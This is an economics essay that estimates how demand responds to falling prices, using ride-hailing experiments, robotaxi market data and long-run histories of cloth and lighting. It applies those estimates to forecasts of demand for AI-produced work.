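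The sample also limits how widely the results apply. The participants were recent Uber customers who had volunteered for a study, and they were younger, richer and better educated than most people in Cairo. Uber ran a parallel test on riders who didn't know they were in an experiment, and they responded much as the participants did in the first week of the main study. So taking part in a study probably didn't change how people reacted to the fares, but people who had never used Uber might react differently.

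### Surge prices in American cities

Uber raises its fares when demand in an area exceeds the supply of drivers, a practice it calls surge pricing. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used these price changes to study demand for UberX, the company's standard service. They had records of nearly 50 million times someone opened the app in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco. They compared people just on either side of a threshold at which the price jumps, who faced almost the same conditions but different fares.

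They estimated that riders got about $1.60 of consumer surplus for every dollar they spent. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a rider would have paid and the actual fare. A large surplus means few people give up their ride when the price goes up. If the demand curve is a straight line, the surplus per dollar spent is 1 ÷ (2ε), where ε is the price elasticity, so $1.60 corresponds to an elasticity of only about 0.3. Christensen and Osman used a similar calculation for Cairo and got a surplus of 43 cents per dollar.

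Both results can be right because they measure responses to different kinds of price change. A person who opens the app during a surge already wants to go somewhere, often in the rain or after a concert, and has a few minutes to decide. A rider who knows that fares will be low for three months can plan around them, by taking a class across town or giving up the bus. In Cairo, Uber use in the half-price group kept rising for three to five weeks before leveling off. An estimate based on a momentary price change misses that adjustment. It also can't distinguish new travel from diverted travel, since Uber doesn't know whether someone who closed the app took a train, waited for the surge to end or stayed home.

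American studies of taxes on rides, reviewed in Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026), found that demand barely responds to price in neighborhoods with poor public transport and few cars, but responds more where people have other ways to travel. This suggests that a good part of the response to ride prices comes from people switching between rides and other transport.

### A chauffeur for a week

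A self-driving car would also make travel easier by freeing its owner from driving. Few people owned one when researchers began to study the effect, so the researchers hired human drivers instead. Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) first tried this in the San Francisco Bay Area, in *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Thirteen people had a chauffeur for up to 60 hours in a week, according to Brenneis (2019) in *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?* Driving increased by 83 percent, according to Brasuell (2019) in *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars*.

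A larger trial in the Sacramento region gave 43 households a chauffeur for one or two weeks. According to *Glimpse of the Future*, the journal article on the trial, the researchers recruited from an existing travel survey and chose households that differed in how much they drove, where they lived and how they usually got around. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) reports that distance driven rose by 60 percent overall and by 121 percent in households with retirees. Older and disabled participants said they had more freedom to travel at night and over long distances.

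But over half of the 60 percent increase was driving with only the chauffeur in the car, whom households sent on errands or sent home to avoid paying for parking. The distance driven with anyone else in the car therefore rose by less than 30 percent. Some of that increase replaced other travel. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022) found that use of public transport fell by 70 percent, ride-hailing by 55 percent and walking by 10 percent. A traffic forecast has to include the empty trips, but 60 percent is far too high as a forecast of how much more people will travel.

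These trials do not yield an elasticity, because the chauffeur was free and the constant-elasticity formula breaks down at a price of zero. The comparison is also weaker than in Cairo, because researchers compared each household's travel with its own travel in the weeks before and after, without a separate group that got no chauffeur. People who have a driver for one week may squeeze in visits and errands they would otherwise have spread over a month, which would exaggerate the effect, but they also have little time to form new habits, which would understate it.

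### Effects on whole cities

If cheap rides draw people off buses and add cars to the road, public transport ridership should fall and congestion should rise after Uber arrives in a city. Many studies have tested this, with conflicting results. Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024), in *VancUber*, screened 2,597 articles and combined the results of the 56 that estimated the effect of ride-hailing on public transport, congestion or road deaths. Estimates for public transport ranged from a 39 percent fall in ridership to a 146 percent rise. The weighted average was a 1.7 percent fall, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average effects on congestion were also near zero, with travel times down 0.9 percent and distance driven down 0.4 percent.

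Hall, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues in his 2026 review that this spread comes partly from real differences between cities and partly from differences in method. The average for public transport also combines a 4 percent fall in bus use with a 2 percent rise in rail use, both statistically significant. A ride can replace a slow bus or take someone to a train station too far to walk to.

Some researchers find much larger losses in particular places. Grant and Sturgeon (2024), in *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?*, analyzed ten years of hourly data on individual routes in the San Francisco Bay Area and found long-term ridership losses of more than 10 percent. An average near zero is therefore a poor forecast for San Francisco. According to a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, ride-hailing took the most passengers from public transport in American cities with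 high incomes and fewer children.

The Cairo result is consistent with a small average effect on cities. Christensen and Osman measured the effect of a large discount on people who already used Uber, while the city studies measure the effect of the service at its normal price on everyone, including the many who never used it. Hall notes that ride-hailing made up only 0.4 percent of all trips in the United States in 2022. At that share, ride-hailing would barely change most cities' travel totals even if all of its trips were new or replaced another trip.

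Surveys of riders avoid that problem by asking people what they would have done without the service. The news site Technical.ly cites a survey in which 12.2 percent said they would not have traveled and 22.2 percent said they would have taken public transport. The share of new trips is much smaller than the roughly one third in Cairo, but the Cairo figure covers only the trips that a discount added, while the survey covers rides at the ordinary price, many of which people would have made some other way.

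### The traveler who sold her car

Survey answers can also mislead because people rearrange their lives around a service. Hall gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can now get a ride whenever something urgent comes up, and who then mostly takes public transport. If a surveyor asks what her latest ride replaced, she will truthfully answer that she would have taken the bus, so the survey counts a lost bus passenger. But without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven everywhere, so in the long run the service led her to drive less and take the bus more.

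The same problem affects surveys about AI. Suppose a company never hires a junior analyst because AI can write its market reports. The company might say it would go without the reports if the AI were unavailable tomorrow, since it has nobody to write them. The survey would count the reports as new demand, even though in the long run the AI had replaced a job.

Hall expects people to change how they make a trip almost at once and how many cars they own over perhaps three to five years, and expects cities to change where they put homes and shops over decades. A 12-week experiment can capture only the first of these changes, because people have little reason to sell a car over a discount that ends in three months. Some studies find that ride-hailing increased car ownership, some that it decreased it, and others that it had no effect.

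Only 21 percent of the papers in the meta-analysis estimated long-run effects. Uber reached nearly every large American and Canadian city within two years, so researchers soon had only small towns left to compare them with. Vancouver was an exception, because British Columbia kept ride-hailing out until January 2020 to protect the taxi trade. Cairncross and colleagues compared it with a weighted average of similar cities that Uber had entered in 2013. They estimated that after five to seven years ride-hailing would have changed public transport use by between −1.3 and +4.1 percent and congestion by between −6.1 and +20.7 percent. These ranges suggest that a large loss of bus and train passengers is unlikely in a city like Vancouver, but that a substantial increase in congestion is possible.

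## Do driverless taxis take work from drivers or add new rides?

Every extra Uber trip that Christensen and Osman's discounts produced in Cairo needed a driver. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, can add trips without creating work for drivers. Drivers in American cities have now faced competition from both human-driven and driverless services. Uber, which started in San Francisco in 2010, made human drivers cheaper and easier to hire. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars. Either service can take rides from competitors or add new ones.

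### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Uber made rides cheaper partly by reducing the share of time drivers spent without a passenger. Cramer and Krueger (2016) found in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* that, in most cities with data, UberX drivers spent a larger share of their time with a passenger than taxi drivers did. Uber also made it much easier to start driving for money, so existing taxi drivers would lose work unless people took enough extra rides to occupy the new drivers.

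*Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), an Oxford study, used census surveys from 2009 to 2015 to compare taxi drivers' hours and pay in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas before and after Uber arrived. Because Uber reached cities in different years, those it had not yet reached served as the control group. Total hours were 8 percent higher after Uber's arrival and self-employed drivers' hours were more than 40 percent higher, but neither increase is statistically significant. The margin of error for total hours runs from a 6 percent loss to a 24 percent gain, so the study found no sign that driving work fell but didn't establish that it rose.

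The evidence on pay is stronger. Taxi drivers who worked as employees earned about 10 percent less an hour after Uber arrived. In the working paper, that estimate falls to 8 percent and is no longer statistically significant when the model includes a separate time trend for each city. The journal version, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), supports the 10 percent figure with several more tests, including a comparison with bus and truck drivers, and again finds no significant change in hours.

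Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues point out in *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024) that these estimates reveal little about the typical taxi driver. In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 163,000 self-employed drivers and only 42,000 employed ones. Estimates that cover only employees therefore miss most drivers, and adding the self-employed mixes longtime taxi drivers with people who joined because of Uber. The researchers instead used tax records to follow the same people from 2010 to 2016.

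They found that the industry had more than three times as many self-employed drivers in 2016 as in 2013, and more than six times as many in 2019. Self-employment in other industries grew by only 6 percent between 2013 and 2016, so a general shift toward self-employment can't explain the increase. But the number of drivers grew much faster than the amount of driving. The average person who joined in 2016 made $2,110 from driving that year after expenses, compared with $12,290 for an established driver in 2011. Many newcomers started partway through the year, and three-quarters of them also had a wage or salary job.

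Established drivers did worse, at least in cities that set no limit on the number of taxis. Four years after Uber arrived, those who had earned less than $12,000 in 2010 were 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year. Low earners who stayed made about $600 less a year than they otherwise would have, and high earners made about $1,200 less, or almost 7 percent. They may also have driven about 80 more miles a week, though Abraham and colleagues inferred mileage from tax deductions.

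In cities that capped the number of taxis, taxi drivers' earnings fell less or not at all. This is probably because a cap leaves some people without a ride, so Uber drivers could serve them without taking passengers from taxis. In New York, taxi drivers' earnings rose slightly. The city required Uber drivers to get a license from its taxi commission, which involved a 24-hour course, an exam and a drug test, and this slowed the entry of new competitors.

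Uber also gave people who lost other jobs another way to earn money. Before it came to a city, few laid-off workers became self-employed drivers. Four years after it arrived, a layoff raised the chance of becoming one by an amount equal to 79 percent of the average rate. Robotaxis put that option at risk, along with the jobs of people who already drive.

### New rides without new jobs

Berger and colleagues compared Uber to cash machines and self-service gas pumps, which spread while the number of bank tellers and the number of workers per gas station grew. Morris (2017), in *New Study Finds Uber Doesn't Put Taxi Drivers Out of Work*, replied that both machines resemble driverless cars more than an app that matches riders with drivers, and doubted that driverless cars would leave much room for drivers. The comparison with cash machines is also too optimistic for driverless cars. A bank that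 opens more branches still needs tellers because cash machines do only part of their job, but additional robotaxi rides create no work for drivers because the car does all of the driving.

The direct effect on drivers depends on how many robotaxi rides would otherwise have gone to them. Suppose robotaxis provide 15 of every 100 rides in a city. If human drivers would have provided all 15, they have lost 15 percent of their rides. If they would have provided none, they have lost nothing and the market has grown by 18 percent, from 85 rides to 100. If they would have provided 10, they have lost about 11 percent of their rides while the market has grown by 5 percent.

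Robotaxis have reached about that size in a few cities. The data company YipitData estimated that they took 15 percent of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). Their share of rides is probably somewhat smaller, because Waymo charges more than its competitors. Market share alone can't show where the riders came from.

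### Waymo's early customers

Uber claims that robotaxis enlarge its market. It has a strong reason to say so, since its share price drops when investors expect robotaxis to replace the company. Even if the claim is true, drivers may not benefit, because Uber can take a commission on a ride whether or not the car has a driver.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) is a rough test of whether driverless taxis replace rides with human drivers or add new ones. The company used emailed receipts to track established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared 268 people who first used Waymo's own service in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

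| Rides per person | Waymo adopters | Never rode Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All services, January–June 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| All services, January–June 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| Change, all services | +11.0% | −11.6% |
| Change, Uber only | −13.8% | −13.2% |

Taken at face value, these figures support Uber's claim. Adopters cut their Uber trips by almost the same percentage as everyone else, and they took about five more rides in total over six months than they would have if their total had fallen as the other group's did. On this reading, Waymo added rides and took almost no work from Uber's drivers.

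But people chose whether to try Waymo, and those who did were already heavy users, with 72 percent more Uber trips than the comparison group. Someone who sold a car or started a job across town in the summer of 2025 would have needed more rides, and so had more reason to try a new service. Without Waymo, they might have used Uber more. If adopters' Uber use would otherwise have stayed level, Uber's drivers lost about 2.6 trips per adopter to Waymo, half the combined increase in Waymo and Lyft rides. YipitData presents the result as an association and warns that it may not apply to later, more typical customers.

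The panel also leaves out buses, private cars and walking, so some of the extra Waymo rides may have replaced bus trips, as discounted Uber rides did in Cairo.

### Fewer trips an hour

Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks what app drivers earn, found that human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent across five areas with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco), compared with 2.6 percent nationally. In Los Angeles they fell by nearly 10 percent. Gross hourly pay rose by about 2 percent nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

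Quartz notes that Gridwise can't attribute these changes to robotaxis, because local demand, the apps' pricing and the season also affect them. Drivers in the robotaxi cities don't seem to have become much idler than drivers elsewhere. The share of working time they spent with passengers fell by 2.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent nationally, according to the report. Trips per hour fell by more than time with passengers, so the average trip must have taken longer, by about 3 percent in the robotaxi cities and 0.5 percent nationally. Longer trips therefore explain most of the gap in trips per hour between those cities and the country as a whole. Trips could have become longer because robotaxis took short city rides and left the longer ones to human drivers, or because traffic slowed down. Pay per trip also rose in most of these cities, which is consistent with longer trips.

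Pay fell in places without robotaxis too. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* cites data from Solo, an app for gig workers, on the hourly earnings of ride and delivery workers in 2025. Among big cities, earnings fell most in Denver, by nearly 8 percent, before Waymo had launched there. In Atlanta, where robotaxis were running, earnings rose by about 1 percent.

Hourly figures can also miss a loss of work. App drivers can log off when business is slow, leaving more rides for those who stay, which keeps trips and pay per hour higher. Total hours would be a better measure. A newer Gridwise analysis found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles were working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Losing rides to Waymo could explain this, but a before-and-after comparison in one city can't rule out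 other causes. In Atlanta, a drivers' union also blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

Limits on where robotaxis can go still protect some human work. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere, though it kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Researchers could use the suspension to test whether robotaxis replace human drivers. If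 human drivers' long trips jumped in the five affected areas but not in the other eight, robotaxis had probably been taking those trips from them.

### Why people pay more for Waymo

Waymo hasn't been cheap, so none of this shows how people respond to cheap robotaxis. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo's rides cost on average 31 percent more than Uber's and 41 percent more than Lyft's. Even so, 70 percent of riders who had tried Waymo preferred it, according to In Business' *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. By January 2026 Waymo's premium in the San Francisco Bay Area had fallen to 13 percent over Uber and 27 percent over Lyft.

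| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

The price gap between Waymo and its competitors narrowed mostly because Uber and Lyft raised their fares. Since April 2025, Waymo's average fare had fallen by 3.6 percent, while Uber's had risen by 12 percent and Lyft's by 7 percent. People who chose Waymo over Uber typically still paid more and waited longer, so they must have wanted something else, such as privacy, a smoother or safer ride, or the novelty.

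Waymo also quadrupled its trips in 2025, according to Quartz. If a 3.6 percent price cut had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity would be about 38. Relative to Uber's rising fares, Waymo became 14 percent cheaper, which would still imply an elasticity of about 9. The elasticity for Uber trips in Cairo was 1.8. Waymo grew mainly by putting more cars in more places, and enough people liked the service to fill them. Its Bay Area fleet alone grew from 800 to more than 1,000 cars.

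Waymo's ridership has kept growing, but more slowly than the company hoped. Early in 2026, Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week and expected to pass a million by the end of the year. In November, *Fortune* put the number at more than half a million.

Tesla charges the kind of low fares that forecasters expect from robotaxis, but not because it removed the driver. In January 2026 its Bay Area cars still carried a human safety driver (Obi, 2026), and Tesla was probably subsidizing the rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla's service has also stayed much smaller than Waymo's. In October 2026 its robotaxis briefly drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin, but Waymo drove seven times as many nationally, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, could end up charging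 more than Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

Popa (2026), in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*, describes an invitation-only plan with priority matching, free cancellations and credits worth 10 percent. At the average San Francisco fare, a subscriber would need about 15 rides a month for the credits to cover the fee. The plan is a small price cut for people who already ride a lot, so it would be of little use in estimating how many others would start riding if fares fell sharply.

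### What cheap robotaxis would change

Lower fares may not make rides better for everyone. Noh, Tunca and Xu's *Evolution of Ride Services* mathematically models competition between an app such as Uber, which can attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission, and a robotaxi company, which has to buy more cars. According to the University of Maryland's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), the robotaxi company enters with low fares and the app has to match them. Riders pay less, but people switch from other transport, so waits get longer and congestion often increases. The total number of vehicles available may fall, perhaps because lower fares drive out more human drivers than there are robotaxis to replace them. In the model, the robotaxi company's entry can leave society worse off when customers are impatient and robotaxis are expensive to run.

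The model shows what could happen under its assumptions. San Francisco hadn't had a fare war by January 2026, when Uber and Lyft were charging more than they had nine months earlier. One may still come once robotaxis cost less to run.

Human drivers could keep some work because demand for rides varies so much. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a market in which a fixed fleet of robotaxis shares uncertain demand with a flexible pool of human drivers. Since idle robotaxis cost their owner money and drivers who stay at home cost the app nothing, a company could buy enough cars for an ordinary Tuesday and rely on people for Saturday nights. Drivers would then find it harder to earn a full-time living from the work.

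Robotaxis also need human labor. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student at George Washington University quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), lists remote operators, customer support staff, maintenance workers and people who coordinate the response to incidents. The cars also need cleaning. Drivers used to do much of this work between fares, and nobody counted it as a separate job. The new jobs may go to different people in different places, since a remote operator doesn't have to live in the city where the car is. Quartz says that a driver in Phoenix spends her earnings there, while most of Waymo's fares go to Alphabet in California.

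Whether support jobs could replace the lost driving depends on how much human time each ride still takes and how many more rides people buy. The research firm S&P Global, whose projections Gridwise cites, expects that robotaxis will probably have to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for a human-driven ride. Suppose robotaxis provided every ride at that price and, purely for illustration, each ride took a tenth of the human work it takes now. People would have to take ten times as many rides to keep total human hours level, which requires a price elasticity of about 2. In Cairo the elasticity for all ride-hailing trips was about 0.7. At that level people would take 2.3 times as many rides as they do now, and human hours would fall by about three-quarters.

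The true elasticity could be higher than 0.7 if all fares fell permanently. It could also be lower for a cut as deep as the one from $3.25 to $1, which is almost 70 percent. Christensen and Osman tested no discount above 50 percent.

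## Does demand keep growing as a service keeps getting cheaper?

An elasticity measured over a modest price cut won't necessarily hold over a huge one. Halving Uber's price in Cairo raised people's total travel by about half, an elasticity of 0.6. If that elasticity also held when the fare fell to a hundredth of its normal price, travel would rise to 16 times its old level, from 205 kilometers a week to more than 3,200. At 30 kilometers an hour, the average person would spend over 15 hours a day traveling.

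Experiments rarely cut prices by more than half, but forecasters want to know what happens to demand if AI does a job for a hundredth of what a person charges. The best evidence comes from goods that got a hundred times cheaper, though this took a century or more.

### Cloth, steel and cars

American cotton mills adopted the power loom in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, the amount of cloth a worker made in an hour rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labor. Employment also grew in steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and in car making after Ford's assembly line in 1913. In all three industries, employment later fell while productivity kept rising. In 1958, textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers and the steel industry employed over 500,000. By 2011, textile mills employed 16,000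 and the steel industry 100,000.

In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen attributes the reversal to how much clothing people already owned. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth filled a large unmet need. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and further price cuts mainly increased sales of draperies and upholstery.

Bessen's model ranks every possible use of cloth by how much it is worth to the buyer. People buy cloth for each use worth more than the price p, so demand is

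D(p) = 1 − F(p),

where F(p) is the share of uses worth less than p, and 1 stands for the quantity people would take if cloth were free. The price elasticity is then

ε = p × f(p) ÷ [1 − F(p)],

where f(p) measures how many uses are worth almost exactly the current price. Suppose the uses are worth anything from $0 to $10, spread evenly. At a price of $9, people buy for 10 percent of the uses, and a 1 percent price cut adds another 0.9 percent of them, which raises sales by 9 percent. At a price of $1, they already buy for 90 percent, and a 1 percent cut raises sales by only about 0.1 percent. Bessen proves that demand also goes from elastic to inelastic as the price falls under several other common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal. If people still do part of the work, employment can therefore rise and then fall even though productivity grows steadily.

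Fitting a lognormal version to the historical data gave these elasticities:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

If the 1910 elasticity for cars had stayed constant, a tenfold price cut would have multiplied sales by nearly six million.

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, also tested a constant elasticity directly and rejected it for all three industries. Bessen's model predicts 134,000 textile jobs in 1995; the actual number was 120,000. It misses the later collapse in jobs because Americans began to import finished clothes. From 1950 to 2011, Bessen attributes 71 percent of the job losses in textiles and 80 percent of those in steel to productivity growing faster than demand.

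The exact elasticities are less certain than the decline. The model treats a cheaper product and a higher wage as equivalent, so its estimates include some growth that came from rising incomes. It also counts yards, tons and vehicles without adjusting for quality. People may stop buying more cars but still spend more on better ones, and buyers of AI work could do the same.

### Two centuries of light

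*The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) traces artificial light in Britain from tallow candles to compact fluorescent bulbs, measured in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens. In 1800, the average person used as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in about 85 hours. By 2000, the average person used as much as one gives in a million hours. In the table, money is in pounds of the year 2000, and spending is price times quantity.

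| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100,000 | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000,000 | £33 |

In the century after 1900, the price of light fell another hundredfold and incomes grew fivefold. Each person's use of light rose 51-fold, but their spending on it fell by half. A forecaster in 1900 who attributed all the growth in use since 1800 to the lower price would have calculated an elasticity of about 1.57. At that elasticity, the hundredfold price drop would have raised use nearly 1,400-fold and spending 14-fold.

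Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of price and income on demand for light separately, using many overlapping 50-year periods. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and fell below one around 1900. Since then it has stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8. Demand for light became inelastic but still responded noticeably to price, unlike demand for cloth.

The rise in elasticity before 1870 doesn't fit Bessen's model, in which it normally falls as a product gets cheaper. Gas reached the growing middle class from the 1840s, and kerosene lamps gave poorer households better light from the 1860s. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light became much more useful once there was enough of it to work, study and socialize at night. An elasticity measured early can therefore underestimate or overestimate the later one.

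Fouquet and Pearson accept that their elasticities could be artifacts of the method, and they discarded some implausible results for the mid-nineteenth century that showed people using far less light as they got richer. They also discuss a rival estimate by Tsao and Waide (2010), who used data from six continents and put both the price and the income elasticity near one. For Britain from 1800 to 2000, those elasticities predict a rise in use per person of about 31,000-fold, while the actual rise was about 12,000-fold. But they predict far too little growth in the nineteenth century and ten times too much in the twentieth, and the two errors partly cancel out.

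### Hours in a day

Travel takes up people's time, unlike lighting, which they can leave on in an empty room. Some transport researchers believe that people spend a roughly constant amount of time traveling, a little over an hour a day. If so, cheaper travel wouldn't make people travel for longer, and they would cover more distance only if they traveled faster.

British data fit this idea fairly well. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025 introduction and main findings* reports that from the early 1970s to the early 2000s, people traveled farther each year but spent about the same time doing it. Its *National Travel Survey 2025* (2026) gives an average of 56 minutes a day for people in England in 2025. Hoffmann (2023), in *Travel time gains VS time constancy*, reviewed the literature and concluded that total travel time has stayed largely constant for decades in regions worldwide.

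Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time isn't constant, except perhaps when averaged over a very large population. Travel time per person rose between 1970 and 2000 in the Kyoto-Osaka-Kobe area, and also rose in three of the four largest French metropolitan areas. A comparison of 12 countries found averages from 39 to 90 minutes but described that range as narrow. Some studies found a stable average per person and others only per traveler (leaving out people who stayed at home), so researchers may have favored whichever measure held steady. Ahmed and Stopher (2014), in *Seventy Minutes Plus or Minus 10*, add that past studies used data and methods too different to allow a proper comparison.

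Even the length of a day, a loose limit on travel time, rules out the largest extrapolations. A day is only 26 times as long as 56 minutes, so travel time can't rise a hundredfold, however cheap travel becomes. But this limits only people's hours, because vehicles can travel empty, as they did in the Sacramento chauffeur trial.

### Possible limits on AI output

Several things could limit demand for AI work. People have only so many hours to read, watch and listen. A company with 400 contracts needs each one translated into Spanish only once. AI could draw up plans for a hundred houses, but somebody still has to pay for the land, bricks and builders.

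Demand also can't stay highly elastic indefinitely, because budgets are limited. At a constant elasticity of 2, a hundredfold price cut would multiply spending by 100. A company that now spends 2 percent of its budget on legal work would then spend twice its entire budget on it.

In music, output is growing much faster than the time people have to listen. In September 2025 the streaming service Deezer was receiving over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28 percent of its uploads (Deezer, 2025). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). At three minutes a track, one day's AI uploads would take more than six months to play without a break.

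These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because someone used software to play tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. If fraud is still that common, real listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

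Deezer holds the share down by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Its detector also recognizes songs from only certain tools, according to Michigan Public (2025), so it may count some AI music as human. Sound quality doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people failed a blind test that asked them to tell two AI songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. Having one track doesn't mean they listen to AI music often, but AI music would probably get more listeners if Deezer recommended it. Much of that listening would replace human music, since people wouldn't have more hours to listen.

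Deezer's figures don't measure how listeners respond to a lower price, because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and playing one more song cost them nothing even before AI. AI made music cheaper to produce, but listeners' time was already scarce. Lack of time could also limit how much people use reports, videos and software, even if AI makes them cheaper to produce.

### New uses and software customers

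Optimists can reply that cloth and light are single products, while AI can do thousands of kinds of work. Once people have enough of one service, they can spend the money they save on others, including ones that don't exist yet. Bessen notes that people who predicted technological unemployment in the past consistently failed to foresee major new uses and sources of demand.

New uses for a product don't always do much to keep demand growing. Bessen's figures for cloth already include draperies, upholstery and every other use people found over nearly two centuries, and the elasticity still fell almost to zero. Entirely new products are a stronger reason to expect growth. When Americans had enough cloth, they bought cars, which didn't bring textile mills more business. But AI could supply many of the new products, so total demand for AI work might keep growing long after demand for translation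 or tax returns had leveled off.

Some evidence suggests that services had more room to grow than manufacturing. Bessen found that from 1984 to 2007, average computer use was associated with employment growth about 1 percent a year faster in industries outside manufacturing, but with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing. When Bessen allowed for permanent differences between industries, however, computer use was associated with weaker employment growth in both groups, especially in manufacturing.

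Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also get around the limit on human attention. One agent might write a program, another test it and a third watch it for faults, without anyone reading the code. But somebody still has to pay for the work. A company might pay for agents to check every invoice, even if nobody reads the thousands of reports that find no errors. Bots that play AI songs on Deezer also consume AI output, but they give no listener anything of value, and Deezer withholds the royalties when it detects them. Programs that nobody uses would likewise add to AI's output without meeting any need.

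### How far forecasts can diverge

Suppose an experiment finds that halving the price of an AI service multiplies its use by 2.8, an elasticity of 1.5. Very different demand curves fit that result:

- **Constant elasticity:** it stays at 1.5 at every price.
- **Wide range of values:** some uses are worth vastly more than others. Their values follow a lognormal distribution (with a standard deviation of 2 in natural logarithms), and buyers start with only about 0.2 percent of what they would take for free.
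- **Narrow range of values:** the values follow an exponential distribution. Use rises to 8^(1−p) times its old level, where p is the new price divided by the old one, so it can never grow more than eightfold.

The results are multiples of the original level.

| | Constant elasticity | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at half the price | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Use at a tenth | 32 | 21 | 6.5 |
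| Use at a hundredth | 1,000 | 140 | 7.8 |
| Spending at a tenth | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Spending at a hundredth | 10 | 1.4 | 0.08 |

When the price halves, spending rises by 41 percent on all three curves. When the price falls to a hundredth of its original level, spending is ten times its original level on one curve and 92 percent below it on another. The wide-range curve looks most like the history of lighting. As its elasticity falls from about 1.6 to 0.6, spending rises and then declines, while use keeps growing.

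A second price cut helps distinguish the curves. Halving the price again multiplies use by 2.8 if the elasticity is constant, but by only 1.7 if the range of values is narrow. The two Uber discounts in Cairo provide a rough test. The elasticity of distance traveled with Uber was 3.5 for the first 25 percent off, but only about 1.7 between 25 and 50 percent off. That decline is consistent with saturation. However, total travel responded more strongly to the second step than to the first, though that estimate is imprecise.

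Demand could also saturate much sooner for AI than it did for cloth. Bessen points out that demand stops being elastic sooner when technology improves faster. Output per hour in cotton textiles grew by 2.9 percent a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain takes about 160 years. If the price of an AI service falls a hundredfold in a decade, an elasticity measured at the start could be badly out of date within a few years.

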